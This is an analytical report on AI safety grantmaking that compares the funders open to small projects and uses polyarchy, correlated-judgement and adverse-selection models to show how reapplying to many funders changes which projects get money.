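# Reapplying across many small funders and the survival of weak AI safety projects

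## Who funds AI safety projects, and how does a rejected project apply again?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Companies and governments pay for part of it, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. A funder, in this setting, is any body or person who can decide alone to give a project money: a foundation, a fund, a private donor, or a regrantor, which is a person who awards grants on their own judgement from a budget that someone else has provided. No central body ranks the proposals. When one funder turns a project down, the applicants can take it to another, with or without changes, and one yes is enough to start the work or keep it going. This is reapplication. (Going back to the same funder is resubmission.)

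A funder that thinks a project is bad can do little beyond withholding its own money. How much this matters depends on who else is giving, how much money they have, and why the first funder said no.

### Where the money is

AI safety has many funders, but one of them has most of the money. The estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion in expected 2026 giving from thirteen funders, with some double counting because a few of them give through one another. About $1 billion of that comes from Coefficient Giving, which was known until recently as Open Philanthropy and is financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

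Little of this funding is open to an outsider with a small proposal. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research. It also runs open calls for training programmes and events, with decisions within three months, and a call for founders of new organisations, with funding starting at $200,000. The next four funders by size (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation) expect to give about $650 million between them. In November 2026, outsiders had almost no way to apply to any of these four.

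That leaves six funders with a general application. Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or roughly 8 percent of the total.

| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Grant size | Time to a decision | What the applicant submits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $64m | about $550,000 on average in the 2026 main round | 6–8 months per round | a form; individuals need a fiscal sponsor |
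| Lightcone Commons | $45m | no published range | about 2 months planned for the first round | four required sections |
| BlueDot Impact | $11m | up to $20,000 (Rapid); $20,000–$200,000 (Seed) | 5 days (Rapid); about 4 weeks (Seed) | 15 minutes (Rapid); 45 minutes (Seed) |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | about $10m | no published range | first reply within 21 days | 1–3 pages and a CV |
| Manifund | $8m | up to $500,000 | days, at the fastest | a public proposal |
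| Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) | $4m | typically $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | a form |

SFF runs grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. It uses the S-process, in which several evaluators score the same applications and software combines their scores with the funders' budgets. It also makes faster awards outside the rounds, called Speculation Grants. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, runs a version of the S-process for any funder who wants to join. BlueDot began as a training organisation and started making grants at scale only this year. By November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. GTR is the grant programme of a Berlin foundation to which the technology investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years. Manifund is a website where applicants post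 proposals in public and regrantors or ordinary donors choose which to fund.

TAIF has the least money of the six. It fills the place of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the obvious first stop for a small project. The LTFF started in 2017, made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, and closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons: other funders now run high-volume programmes in the same areas, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and the grants that most excited the outgoing lead were often the ones that created legal trouble for the fund's parent charity. About $3.7 million remained. Roughly $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and about $0.9 million to TAIF as a seed grant. TAIF has a new team under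 Lowe Lundin and a somewhat different scope, so donors and applicants should not treat it as the same fund. Giving What We Can declines, in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, to apply its evaluation of the LTFF to TAIF. By 1 November TAIF had published no grants.

Reapplying to other funders is less useful for projects that need a lot of money. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. If it had refused, Redwood would have needed about a quarter of the six open funders' total annual giving in each of those years to replace the money. For an organisation of that size, a rejection from Coefficient Giving is close to final. But any of the six, except perhaps TAIF, could without much strain fund a project that needs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

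### One project, four funders

Suppose two researchers want $60,000 to spend six months testing whether one AI model can spot bugs that another model has deliberately written into code. They have no organisation behind them, which rules out the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF tells applicants that it cannot recommend money to individuals unless they have a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the grant for them.

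They apply to TAIF first. Suppose they spend two full days on the proposal, working out the experiments, the budget, and the argument for why the project matters. TAIF rejects it eight weeks later.

They then apply to BlueDot's Seed Grants. The form takes about 45 minutes, and they have already done the hard thinking. Nobody at BlueDot knows that TAIF has read and declined this proposal unless the pair mention it or someone at one fund happens to ask someone at the other. After four weeks, BlueDot declines it too.

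The pair apply to Manifund third and can paste in most of the text from their earlier applications. Manifund has no decision date. A regrantor may fund the project within days, or nobody may ever fund it, and the pair give it a month. Because every proposal is public, this is the only failure in the sequence that outsiders can see, though they can't see that TAIF and BlueDot turned the project down first.

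The pair's last attempt is Lightcone Commons. Applying may take almost no work, since the platform has imported live applications from Manifund and they need only update theirs. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, planned about two months between the first round's deadline and its recommendations; he has since said he hopes for monthly rounds and waits of two to three weeks. Evaluators and funders on the platform can by default see how the others rank a project, but they cannot see what BlueDot thought of it. They may learn TAIF's view, because Lundin, who runs TAIF, is also one of the fifteen evaluators whom Lightcone Commons has confirmed. Lundin might well recognise the proposal and could rank it low. But no evaluator or funder can block a grant that another funder wants to make, so the pair will get their $60,000 if one funder likes the project.

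They spent perhaps three days working on the four applications, two of them on the first, so each further attempt takes little work. The wait is the bigger problem. Applying to one funder after another takes about 25 weeks, while sending all four applications in the same week would have taken about two months. EA Funds, which runs TAIF, worries that applicants who cannot get money in time will settle for a PhD or a secure job. Delay therefore does reduce the number of projects, but there is no reason to think it removes the worse ones. It may remove the better ones, because the people with the best alternatives can leave soonest.

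A pair refused four times could still apply elsewhere. GTR asks for one to three pages and a CV. BlueDot's Rapid Grants offer up to $20,000 through a form that takes 15 minutes, enough to run a third of the project and reapply with early results. New sources of funding also keep appearing. In a post on new opportunities, Manifund described how the researcher Leo Gao wrote up a plan for small grants, launched it the same day, and had soon made ten grants of $10,000 each.

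### Why funders say no

A funder may reject a project it thinks well of. People naturally assume that a rejected project was poor, with a plan that could not have answered the research question, for example, or applicants who lacked the skills to carry it out, but this is only one of several reasons for rejection.

Poor fit is probably the most ordinary reason for rejection. TAIF supports biosecurity work only where it meets AI, so it would reject even an excellent proposal on vaccine stockpiles. Funders also differ in taste. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* calls for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems, and Gao asked for unusual ideas and said incremental academic work was unwelcome. Our pair's small, careful bug-spotting study might disappoint both of these funders and still be exactly what a third wants.

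Funders also receive more good proposals than they can fund. The public funding site grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round in 2026 that drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but only 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, also expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets.

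Legal limits also restrict what funders can support. The Long-Term Future Fund found grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work near policy advocacy so disproportionately slow and risky that its lead began to choose what to consider based on what the parent charity could handle. SFF can generally recommend money to for-profits only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Habryka thinks it is close to impossible to send grants to Russia or India. A rejection caused by one of these limits tells neither the applicant nor anyone else who hears about it whether the project is good.

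Suspected harm is the reason for rejection that should worry the next funder most. A study might give attackers a working method, for example, or a clumsy campaign might turn officials against AI safety. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Claire Zabel, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, said that in her experience a substantial fraction of rejected applications, though far from all, looked harmful in expectation and not merely poor value. This is one grantmaker's impression rather than a count, but she had read a great many applications.

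Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart. Open Philanthropy once felt it had to say publicly that it declines the vast majority of what it sees, for many different reasons, and that a refusal alone does not show why.

### Weak projects and failing agendas

Rejection is a poor guide to whether a project is weak, so this report defines a weak project as one that would not be worth its cost if all the relevant facts were known. Funding a weak project is a false acceptance, and turning away a strong one is a false rejection. Reapplying gives strong projects more chances to be funded, but it does the same for weak ones.

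Whether a project is worth funding depends on the facts at the time of the decision, not on how it turns out. Suppose a $60,000 project has a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $2 million. Its expected value is $100,000, so it is worth funding even if it comes to nothing, as it will nineteen times out of twenty. EA Funds expects most of TAIF's grants to come to nothing, and an occasional large success to make up for the rest.

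This makes mistakes hard to spot afterwards. A project with a 1 percent chance of the same success has an expected value of $20,000 and is plainly weak. If one fund made twenty independent grants to projects like the earlier one and another made twenty to projects this weak, the first would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no successes and the second an 82 percent chance. Twenty disappointing grants would be some evidence against the fund that made them, but not nearly enough to show that it had chosen weak projects.

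A failing agenda poses the same problem over several years. It is a line of research whose results so far no longer justify further funding, though the researchers pursuing it often disagree. A 2026 exchange under a post by Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, shows how widely informed people can differ. Braun wrote that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious research, and he wanted to celebrate people who had pursued ambitious directions that had not worked out, or not yet. He included work that many others could see at the time was not going to succeed, as long as it was unlikely to do active harm.

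One commenter was glad that some of this work had happened but thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what goes on inside neural networks, had probably been pretty bad for the field, mainly because capable people had spent years on it when they could have done something else. Braun answered with a list of ambitious work he thought was or had been of high expected value, including some of mechanistic interpretability. He also listed deep learning theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are), but the commenter was not excited to see more people encouraged into either.

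Neither of them could have settled the disagreement by pointing to a result. Whether an agenda has earned another year depends partly on what its researchers would otherwise have done, which nobody observes. It also depends on how long one should wait. As Braun said, ambitious proposals typically lack good short-term milestones, so three years without a breakthrough doesn't distinguish a promising agenda from a dead one. There is also no neutral panel to decide. Another commenter guessed that only a few dozen people are equipped to evaluate such proposals seriously, and that they tend to have strong opinions and favourite directions of their own. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking.

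Even the factual question of whether funders neglect ambitious research was hard to settle. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that around $40 million of the organization's grants over the previous year had gone to technical researchers who use mathematical methods to seek higher-assurance safety and who know the field's online literature well. That counts against any claim that such work cannot get funded, but Braun never meant that, and he noted that every direction on his list had some funding. The figure also does not quite measure what he had in mind, since some of the examples on his list are not mathematical in that sense, and the grantmaker said that it did not settle the question.

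He also thought that more varied funding would help. A researcher whom one funder has given up on could then find another, which is good if he is right about those agendas. But if the commenter is right about interpretability, varied funding would also pay for more years of work that the field would be better off without.

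## How does the number of funders change the chance that a weak project is funded?

Each extra funder gives a project another chance, which helps weak projects more than strong ones. A strong project usually gets money from one of the first few funders it tries, while a weak one usually doesn't, so most of the projects funded only because there is an eighth or ninth funder are weak.

### One yes or two

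*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) is the standard economic analysis. It compares two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes get them wrong. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau reads each project and passes the ones it likes to a higher bureau, which must also approve them. In a polyarchy, two firms decide independently. A project that one firm rejects goes to the other, and approval from either is enough. Neither firm can tell a new project from one that the other has already rejected. BlueDot was in the same position when the pair with the bug-spotting study came to it from TAIF.

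Let p be the chance that one reader approves a given project. The hierarchy funds the project only if both readers approve it, so the chance of funding is p². The polyarchy funds it unless both readers reject it, so the chance is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). This is higher than the hierarchy's chance by 2p(1 − p), for good and bad projects alike, so a polyarchy makes fewer false rejections and more false acceptances.

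The gap of 2p(1 − p) is also the chance that the two readers disagree, because the two structures give different results only when the verdict is split. In that case, a polyarchy funds the project and a hierarchy rejects it. The polyarchy is therefore the better structure whenever the projects with split verdicts are, taken together, worth funding.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to any number of reviewers. If each of n funders independently accepts the project with probability p, all of them reject it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

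### A hundred projects

Suppose 100 projects need money, 20 strong and 80 weak. Each funder accepts a strong project with probability 0.5 and a weak one with probability 0.1. Each project applies to one funder at a time until one accepts it or none are left.

| Independent funders | Strong projects funded | Weak projects funded | Weak share of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (10 of 20) | 10% (8 of 80) | 44% |
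| 2 | 75% (15) | 19% (15) | 50% |
| 5 | 97% (19) | 41% (33) | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% (20) | 65% (52) | 72% |

One funder backs half the strong projects and 8 weak ones. Ten funders together back practically all the strong projects, but also 52 weak ones. The second funder adds 5 strong projects and about 7 weak ones, while the tenth adds 3 weak projects and an average of only 0.02 strong ones.

One careful funder barely lowers the chance that a weak project is funded. If one of the ten started rejecting all of them, the share of weak projects funded would fall only from 65 percent to 61 percent.

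Whether the extra funders are worth having depends on what each kind of project gains or loses. Take the $60,000 projects from the previous section, where the strong one had an expected value of $100,000 and the weak one $20,000. Each strong project then gains $40,000 on average and each weak one loses $40,000. A single funder comes out $80,000 ahead, and ten funders together lose about $1.3 million. But the answer changes quickly if strong projects are worth more. If a strong project gains ten times what a weak one loses, the best number of funders is five, and at a hundred times it is nine. High ratios are plausible, because a project that merely wastes money can't lose more than it cost, while a good one has no such ceiling. (Harmful projects can lose far more, and there the unilateralist's curse applies.)

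The invented funder in this example accepts 18 projects out of 100, which is a high rate. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten's grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications, about 6 percent, and the grantmaking.ai round funded about the same share. Cutting the acceptance probabilities for strong and weak projects to a third of their original values gives a funder that accepts 6 percent. Ten such funders would fund 84 percent of the strong projects and 29 percent of the weak ones. The weak share of funded projects would still rise with these stricter funders, but more slowly, from 44 percent to 58 percent instead of 72 percent.

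### When funders think alike

Real funders don't decide independently. They read the same papers, know many of the same people, and sometimes share evaluators and donors. At least five of the fifteen evaluators Lightcone Commons has confirmed are also on SFF's public list of people who can approve its fast grants: Oliver Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. SFF's two funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also put money into Lightcone Commons.

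A beta-binomial model is a simple way to allow for this. It gives each project its own level of appeal, the probability that any given funder will like it, and lets the funders decide independently once that level is set. The levels vary from project to project according to a beta distribution, with an average of 0.5 for strong projects and 0.1 for weak ones. The more they vary, the more the funders agree with one another. If ρ is the correlation between two funders' decisions, a project that has already collected k − 1 rejections gets a yes from the next funder with probability

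p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + (k − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0 this equals p. At ρ = 0.5 it simplifies to p/k, so a weak project has a 10 percent chance at its first funder, 5 percent at its second and 1 percent at its tenth. About 62 percent of weak projects have less than a 1 percent chance with each funder, and about 8 percent have more than a 50 percent chance with each.

With ten funders and a correlation of 0.5, a weak project's chance of getting money falls from 65 percent to about 26 percent, and a strong project's from 99.9 percent to about 82 percent. Weak projects make up 56 percent of those funded. The ten funders are roughly equivalent to two or three independent ones. The correlation keeps many weak projects from being funded, but it also leaves three or four of the 20 strong projects with nothing, because whatever put off the first funder tends to put off the rest.

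The 0.5 is an assumption. The true figure is probably well above zero, given the shared evaluators, and well below one, given the disagreements over interpretability and agent foundations. It probably also differs by type of project, with funders agreeing more about a sloppy budget than about whether an ambitious theory will ever work.

### When applicants stop

Applicants also give up. Let q be the chance that the next funder says yes, V be how much more the grant is worth to the applicants than what they would otherwise do, and c be how much the time and effort of one more application are worth to them. They should apply as long as qV is greater than c.

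If funders decide independently, a rejection doesn't change q, the chance that the next funder approves the project. Anyone who found the first application worth making will then feel the same about the tenth, unless it takes more effort. If funders' decisions are correlated, each rejection lowers the chance that the next funder approves, and at some point the applicants should stop.

Suppose the grant is worth $20,000 more to our pair than their next-best option, and they value a day of their joint time at $900. At that rate, their first application cost them $1,800 and each later one about $300. The table applies these figures to all 100 projects, with ten funders, a correlation of 0.5, and applicants who know whether their own project is strong.

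| Cost of each further application | Most funders a strong project tries | Most funders a weak project tries | Strong projects funded | Weak projects funded | Weak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 (a new proposal every time) | 5 | 1 | 15 | 8 | 35% |
| $300 (mostly pasted text) | 10 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 52% |
| $50 (a very short form) | 10 | 10 | 16 | 21 | 56% |

Reusing text accounts for most of the difference. It more than doubles the number of weak projects that get funded and adds only one or two strong ones. Making applications even easier matters less, because a weak project that has already been rejected six times has little chance with any funder.

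Expensive applications are a good filter here only if applicants know how good their projects are. People who wrongly believe that their weak project is strong would try five funders even at $1,800 per application. A strong pair with a good job offer wouldn't apply even once if the grant was worth only $3,000 more to them than the job. Expensive applications deter people with low expectations or good alternatives, and only some of those people have weak projects.

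SFF and an evaluator from its 2026 round argued about this in public that year. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, the evaluator complained that the application was exceptionally long and kept some promising projects from applying. SFF's team replied that a shorter, simpler form would bring in more low-effort submissions, which would compete with the careful ones for attention. (A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can run past 100 pages, thought SFF's was easy.) Both effects are real, but neither side had figures showing which is larger.

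SFF's worry is reasonable because reviewers' attention is scarce. In the model of Sah and Stiglitz, the expected number of readings per project is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p. With ten independent funders, a strong project gets two readings on average and a weak one gets six and a half. The 100 projects get about 560 readings in total, and 93 percent of those go to weak projects. At SFF, about 200 proposals reached the recommenders in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. The recommender who complained recalled being asked to glance at 150 to 200 of them in an hour, or roughly 20 seconds each. Funders who read that fast will make more mistakes in both directions, and the gap between the approval chances of 0.5 and 0.1 will shrink. Some funders have started to filter proposals before anyone reads them. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving's call for founders automatically drops submissions that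 appear to be AI-generated.

### Part of the money

A funder can also pay for part of a project. This makes survival easier if the project can run on part of its budget, as our pair's project could on a Rapid Grant from BlueDot.

If the project can't start without its full budget, partial funding has the opposite effect. Suppose each funder will pay at most half, so a project needs two approvals. With ten independent funders, a weak project's chance drops from 65 percent to 26 percent, while a strong project's drops only from 99.9 percent to 99 percent, because nearly all strong projects in this example would get several approvals anyway.

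A committee takes this further by having everyone read every project and requiring a set number to approve. Sah and Stiglitz found that the best number of required approvals rises with the size of the committee, but more slowly. In the running example, if a strong project gains as much as a weak one loses, the best rule for a committee of ten is to require four approvals. It would fund about 17 strong projects and one weak one. If the same ten people, with the same judgement, could each fund projects alone, they would fund 20 strong projects and 52 weak ones.

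So the one-yes rule discards much of what funders collectively know. But the committee has to do 1,000 readings, compared with 560 under the one-yes rule. Its extra votes would also be less informative if funders' judgements were correlated, and a funder with an unusual and correct view would need to persuade three others.

### Higher bars

Funders can respond by becoming stricter. In the second half of Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 analysis, each reader estimates a project's value with some random error and accepts the project if the estimate clears a bar. Firms in a polyarchy then set a higher bar than bureaus in a hierarchy, because each firm knows that nobody will recheck its approvals and that the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it reviews.

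Suppose the errors in the running example are bell-shaped. To keep a weak project's overall chance of funding at 10 percent with ten independent funders, each funder has to cut its own acceptance rate for weak projects from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Each funder then accepts only 15 percent of strong projects, but 81 percent of strong projects are accepted by at least one of the ten. Ten strict funders therefore back 8 weak projects, the same number as one lenient funder, and 16 strong projects, compared with the lenient funder's 10.

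This strategy leads to many rejections. Strong projects would need about five readings on average, which can take most of a year if they apply to one funder at a time, and the funders' total reading would rise from 560 to about 870. The strategy also works badly if funders are less independent than they think. With the same high bar and a correlation of 0.5, the ten funders would back 3 percent of the weak projects but only 37 percent of the strong ones, fewer strong projects than one lenient funder would back alone.

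Sah and Stiglitz also found a case where adjustable bars make polyarchy the better structure when most projects are bad, the reverse of their result with fixed bars. This case assumes that errors in judging projects have a maximum size, so a high enough bar blocks every bad project and a second reader can only rescue good ones. That assumption seems unlikely to hold for AI safety proposals, where a weak project can look excellent to someone.

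Each funder sets its own bar for funding, and those that reject more projects leave a worse pool of applicants for the others.

A tight budget makes funders raise their bars even if they don't coordinate. If the ten funders together had money for only 18 projects, the number the single lenient funder backed, they would have to be even stricter, and would fund 13 or 14 strong projects and 4 or 5 weak ones. Splitting a fixed budget among more independent funders can therefore improve the mix of projects it supports. The large number of weak projects funded in the first table comes from new funders who bring new money and keep the old bar. Funding has been growing. SFF had expected to distribute $14–28 million through its 2026 main round, and Manifund puts the amount SFF recommended at $63 million. Lightcone Commons first expected a round of $15–25 million and now expects about $45 million.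 These figures don't show that either has lowered its bar, but tight budgets now do less to keep bars high.

### Forty people who can each say yes

More people can approve a grant than there are funders. SFF alone has about 40 "Speculators", mostly with budgets of around $400,000 to $500,000, who can each approve a grant without anyone else's agreement and are expected only to tell the others. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began, and a grant can come through as little as a week after the request, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Lightcone Commons also has "direct grantors", who can make immediate grants on their own.

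With the acceptance rates from the running example, a weak project would have a 98.5 percent chance of being accepted by at least one of the 40 Speculators if they all read every application and judged independently. If their judgments had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 35 percent. The real chance could be lower than either figure, because Speculators have limited budgets and don't have to read every application.

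The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, but this figure doesn't show what share of all applicants received one. A Speculation Grant guarantees an application a place in the main round. SFF explains that the only other way in is for one of the round's recommenders to add the application directly, which is rare, so most applications without a Speculation Grant never reach the round. Suppose 190 applications get in with a Speculation Grant and 10 without. The figure is 95 percent whether 300 people applied or 2,000, but the share of applicants who received a Speculation Grant would be 63 percent in the first case and under 10 percent in the second.

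A project keeps its Speculation Grant even if the round recommends nothing for it. If the round does recommend money, SFF subtracts the Speculation Grant from that amount. The 2026 round began with about 200 proposals and ended with 115 recommended grants. If the 95 percent figure held that year, about 75 projects received money through one Speculator's decision and then got nothing more from the round. Not all of them were weak or unpopular with the evaluators, since SFF's operating company declined to pass on some grants that evaluators had recommended.

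The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) encourages unsuccessful applicants to apply again, because each annual round brings in new recommenders who may see the project differently. Reapplying to SFF is therefore much like applying to a new funder.

SFF restrains Speculators by adjusting their budgets after they make grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an organisation. The next round's recommenders then judge how valuable that grant was, excluding Alice's scores if she is one of them. If they value it at $33,000, measured against the best dollar spent in the round, and Tallinn has set aside enough to triple such values, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000. If they value it at nothing, she is left with $150,000. Speculators who keep backing projects that the recommenders think worthless will eventually run out of money.

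The rule works slowly, because each grant goes out before anyone scores it. It also rewards Speculators for guessing what the recommenders will like. SFF tells them they are free to spend on things the round is unlikely to value, but those who do will tend to have less to spend next time. Over several rounds, this should make the 40 judgements more alike, which would stop some weak projects but also some strong ones that only an unusual Speculator would have backed.

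## What should a funder infer when others have already said no?

A funder should usually think less of a project that others have rejected, but how much less depends on why they rejected it. A later funder often doesn't know the reason, and may not know that anyone else has read the proposal. This creates adverse selection, because other funders have already funded many of the better projects and those still looking for money are worse on average than the original pool.

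### Known rejections

In the running example, 20 of 100 projects are strong, and each funder accepts a strong project with probability 0.5 and a weak one with probability 0.1. The first funder rejects 10 strong projects and 72 weak ones. Strong projects therefore make up 12 percent of the rejects, down from 20 percent of the original pool.

Bayes' rule extends this to any number of rejections. The odds that a project is strong start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each independent rejection multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the later funder then reads the proposal and likes it, that multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5.

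| Earlier rejections | Chance the project is strong (independent funders) | Chance once the later funder likes it | Chance the project is strong (correlation of 0.5) | Chance once the later funder likes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 56% | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 12% | 41% | 12% | 41% |
| 3 | 4% | 18% | 9% | 32% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 6% | 7% | 28% |

If funders judge independently, a favourable reading outweighs two earlier rejections but not three. The right-hand columns use the beta-binomial model from the previous section. When funders think alike, the third and fifth rejections add little to what the first one showed, so a long list of rejections is weaker evidence against a project than its length suggests.

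Whether an 18 percent chance is good enough depends on the stakes. If a strong project gains as much as a weak one loses, a funder needs better than even odds, and in this example should back only projects that nobody has rejected. If a strong project gains ten times what a weak one loses, any chance above 9 percent is worth funding. A funder who likes a project should then back it after up to four independent rejections, but not after five.

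### Rejections nobody mentions

A later funder usually can't tell how many others have rejected a project. Suppose there are five funders, and each project applies to them one at a time in random order until one accepts it or all have refused. Together the funders receive about 366 applications from the 100 projects, or about 73 each. Fewer than 8 of those 73, about 11 percent, come from strong projects.

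The share is so low because weak projects apply more often. A strong project sends 1.9 applications on average before it finds money or runs out of funders, and a weak one sends 4.1. Even if its reviewers are as accurate as they think, a funder who assumes that every application is new will expect 56 percent of the projects it likes to be strong, when the true figure is 37 percent.

A new funder gets a weaker pool of applicants than established funders do, because it also receives applications from projects that everyone else has already refused. If a sixth funder opened while three years' worth of such projects were still looking for money, only about 4 percent of its first year's applications would come from strong projects, compared with 9 or 10 percent for the five established funders. Several of the funders now open to small AI safety projects are new, and Lightcone Commons imported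 live applications from Manifund, some of which regrantors may have already passed over.

The problem remains when projects apply to all five funders at once. Each funder then sees all 100 projects, and 20 percent of them are strong. But a funder's money determines whether a project happens only if the other four say no, and only about 11 percent of the projects that exactly one funder likes are strong. *Simultaneous Search and Adverse Selection* (Auster, Gottardi and Wolthoff, 2025) studies markets in which people with private information can contact several trading partners at once. It finds that easier contact helps people find a partner but makes it harder to tell good types from bad, and that the net effect can be a loss.

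### What happens when banks reject borrowers

Economists worked most of this out for lending, where a borrower turned down by one bank can try the next. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that run independent, imperfect tests on each applicant and compete by announcing interest rates. With more banks, more applicants pass at least one test, so the average borrower who gets a loan is less creditworthy. Broecker also found that if all banks charge the same rate, each has a reason to charge slightly less. Borrowers take the lowest rate they are offered, so the bank with the lowest rate gets everyone who passes its test, while a bank with a higher rate gets people whom the cheaper banks refused.

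Funders can encourage applicants to try them first by deciding quickly or asking for less paperwork. A fast funder sees more new proposals and fewer that others have already rejected, so speed benefits the funder as well as applicants.

The 11 percent above comes from the hidden-history model that Shaffer (1997) set up in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*. Shaffer assumes that borrowers are good or bad, banks are equally accurate, the interest rate is fixed, and rejected borrowers go from bank to bank in random order. In this model, the share of lending that banks lose always rises with the number of banks. Total profits can still rise if there are enough good borrowers and each is profitable enough.

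Shaffer then looked for the effect in data on all US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995. New banks wrote off fewer loans than average in their first year, before many loans had time to fail. From their third year to their sixth, they wrote off loans at about twice the rate of mature banks, and their rate did not come close to normal until the tenth. This fits the idea that new banks attract applicants whom other banks have rejected. Inexperienced lending could also explain it, although regulators require new banks to hire experienced people for the main jobs.

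Shaffer found that among nearly 3,000 mature banks in 1990, loan losses were higher in cities with more banks. The loss rate was about 0.03 percentage points higher with six banks than with five, compared with an average of about 1 percent. The pattern held for commercial loans but not for consumer loans, perhaps because all banks check consumers against the same credit bureaus. Shaffer could not rule out other causes. He also found that household incomes had grown faster in cities with more banks, so higher loan losses did not coincide with a worse result for the city.

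A shared test would reduce the losses, but it would also reject more good applicants, which matters more to funders than to banks. Shaffer calculates that 20 banks that each judge borrowers with 90 percent accuracy would together lose the same share of their lending as banks that all rely on one common test with 53 percent accuracy, only slightly better than a coin toss. But the common test would permanently turn away 47 percent of good borrowers, whereas the 20 independent banks would between them lend to practically all of them.

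More recent evidence is consistent with Shaffer's. *Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets* (Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner, 2026) used confidential records of 21,924 US corporate loans, including each bank's private estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Each additional bank in a county was associated with a rise of 0.011 percentage points in that estimate, which averaged 1.34 percent. The effect disappeared for firms with mostly tangible assets, which any bank can value.

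Beyhaghi and colleagues also found a case where the lack of a loan from a big bank became a weaker sign that a firm was risky. From 2016, US regulators made the largest banks hold extra capital, and those banks cut back their lending. Interest rates and estimated default risk then fell in the counties where those banks had been most active. Beyhaghi and colleagues explain that other lenders had less reason to worry about a firm without a big-bank loan, since the bank might have lacked capacity and never assessed the firm. Similarly, a funder should treat a rejection as a weaker warning if the funder that issued it had run out of money.

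The effect can also be real but not matter much. Darmouni (2020), in *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch*, studied large US corporate loans during the 2007–09 financial crisis. Lenders used what they privately knew to choose which borrowers to drop, so borrowers looking for a new lender were worse than average. But this effect seemed too small to explain the credit crunch.

### When applying costs almost nothing

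*Search with Adverse Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2011; published in *Econometrica* in 2016) examines what happens as searching gets cheap. In its example, a homeowner needs a repair and knows whether the job will be cheap or expensive to do. She approaches contractors one at a time, at a small cost each time, and offers a price. Each contractor forms a rough impression of the job but can't see how many others she has approached. The job would cost every contractor the same amount to do.

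A homeowner with an expensive job has a reason to keep approaching contractors until one mistakes it for a cheap job. Contractors know this, so when a homeowner approaches them, they think the job is more likely to be expensive before they have looked at it. If homeowners with expensive jobs approach twice as many contractors as those with cheap jobs, a contractor who is approached should double the odds that the job is expensive.

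As the cost of searching falls towards zero, this can cancel out everything the contractors learn from looking. Lauermann and Wolinsky show that both kinds of homeowner then end up paying the same price, if there is a limit to how convincing any single impression can be. In an auction with a fixed number of bidders, the price still reflects some of what the bidders learn, because the homeowner can't keep collecting opinions until she gets one she likes.

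The running example behaves the same way if there are unlimited funders and nobody gives up. A strong project then needs two applications on average and a weak one needs ten, so less than 5 percent of applications come from strong projects. A favourable reading raises the chance that a project is strong only to 20 percent, the same as the share of strong projects in the original pool, because every project eventually gets funded. Real applicants do give up, but short forms and pasted text make reapplying easier, which brings AI safety funding closer to this case.

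### Where grants differ from loans

A bank that expects a worse pool of borrowers can charge them more. A funder can only refuse, give less, or attach conditions.

The bank also earns at most the interest on a good loan, so it has to care about the average borrower. A funder can accept many failures for one large success, so a pool of applications may still be well worth reading if 11 percent of them are strong.

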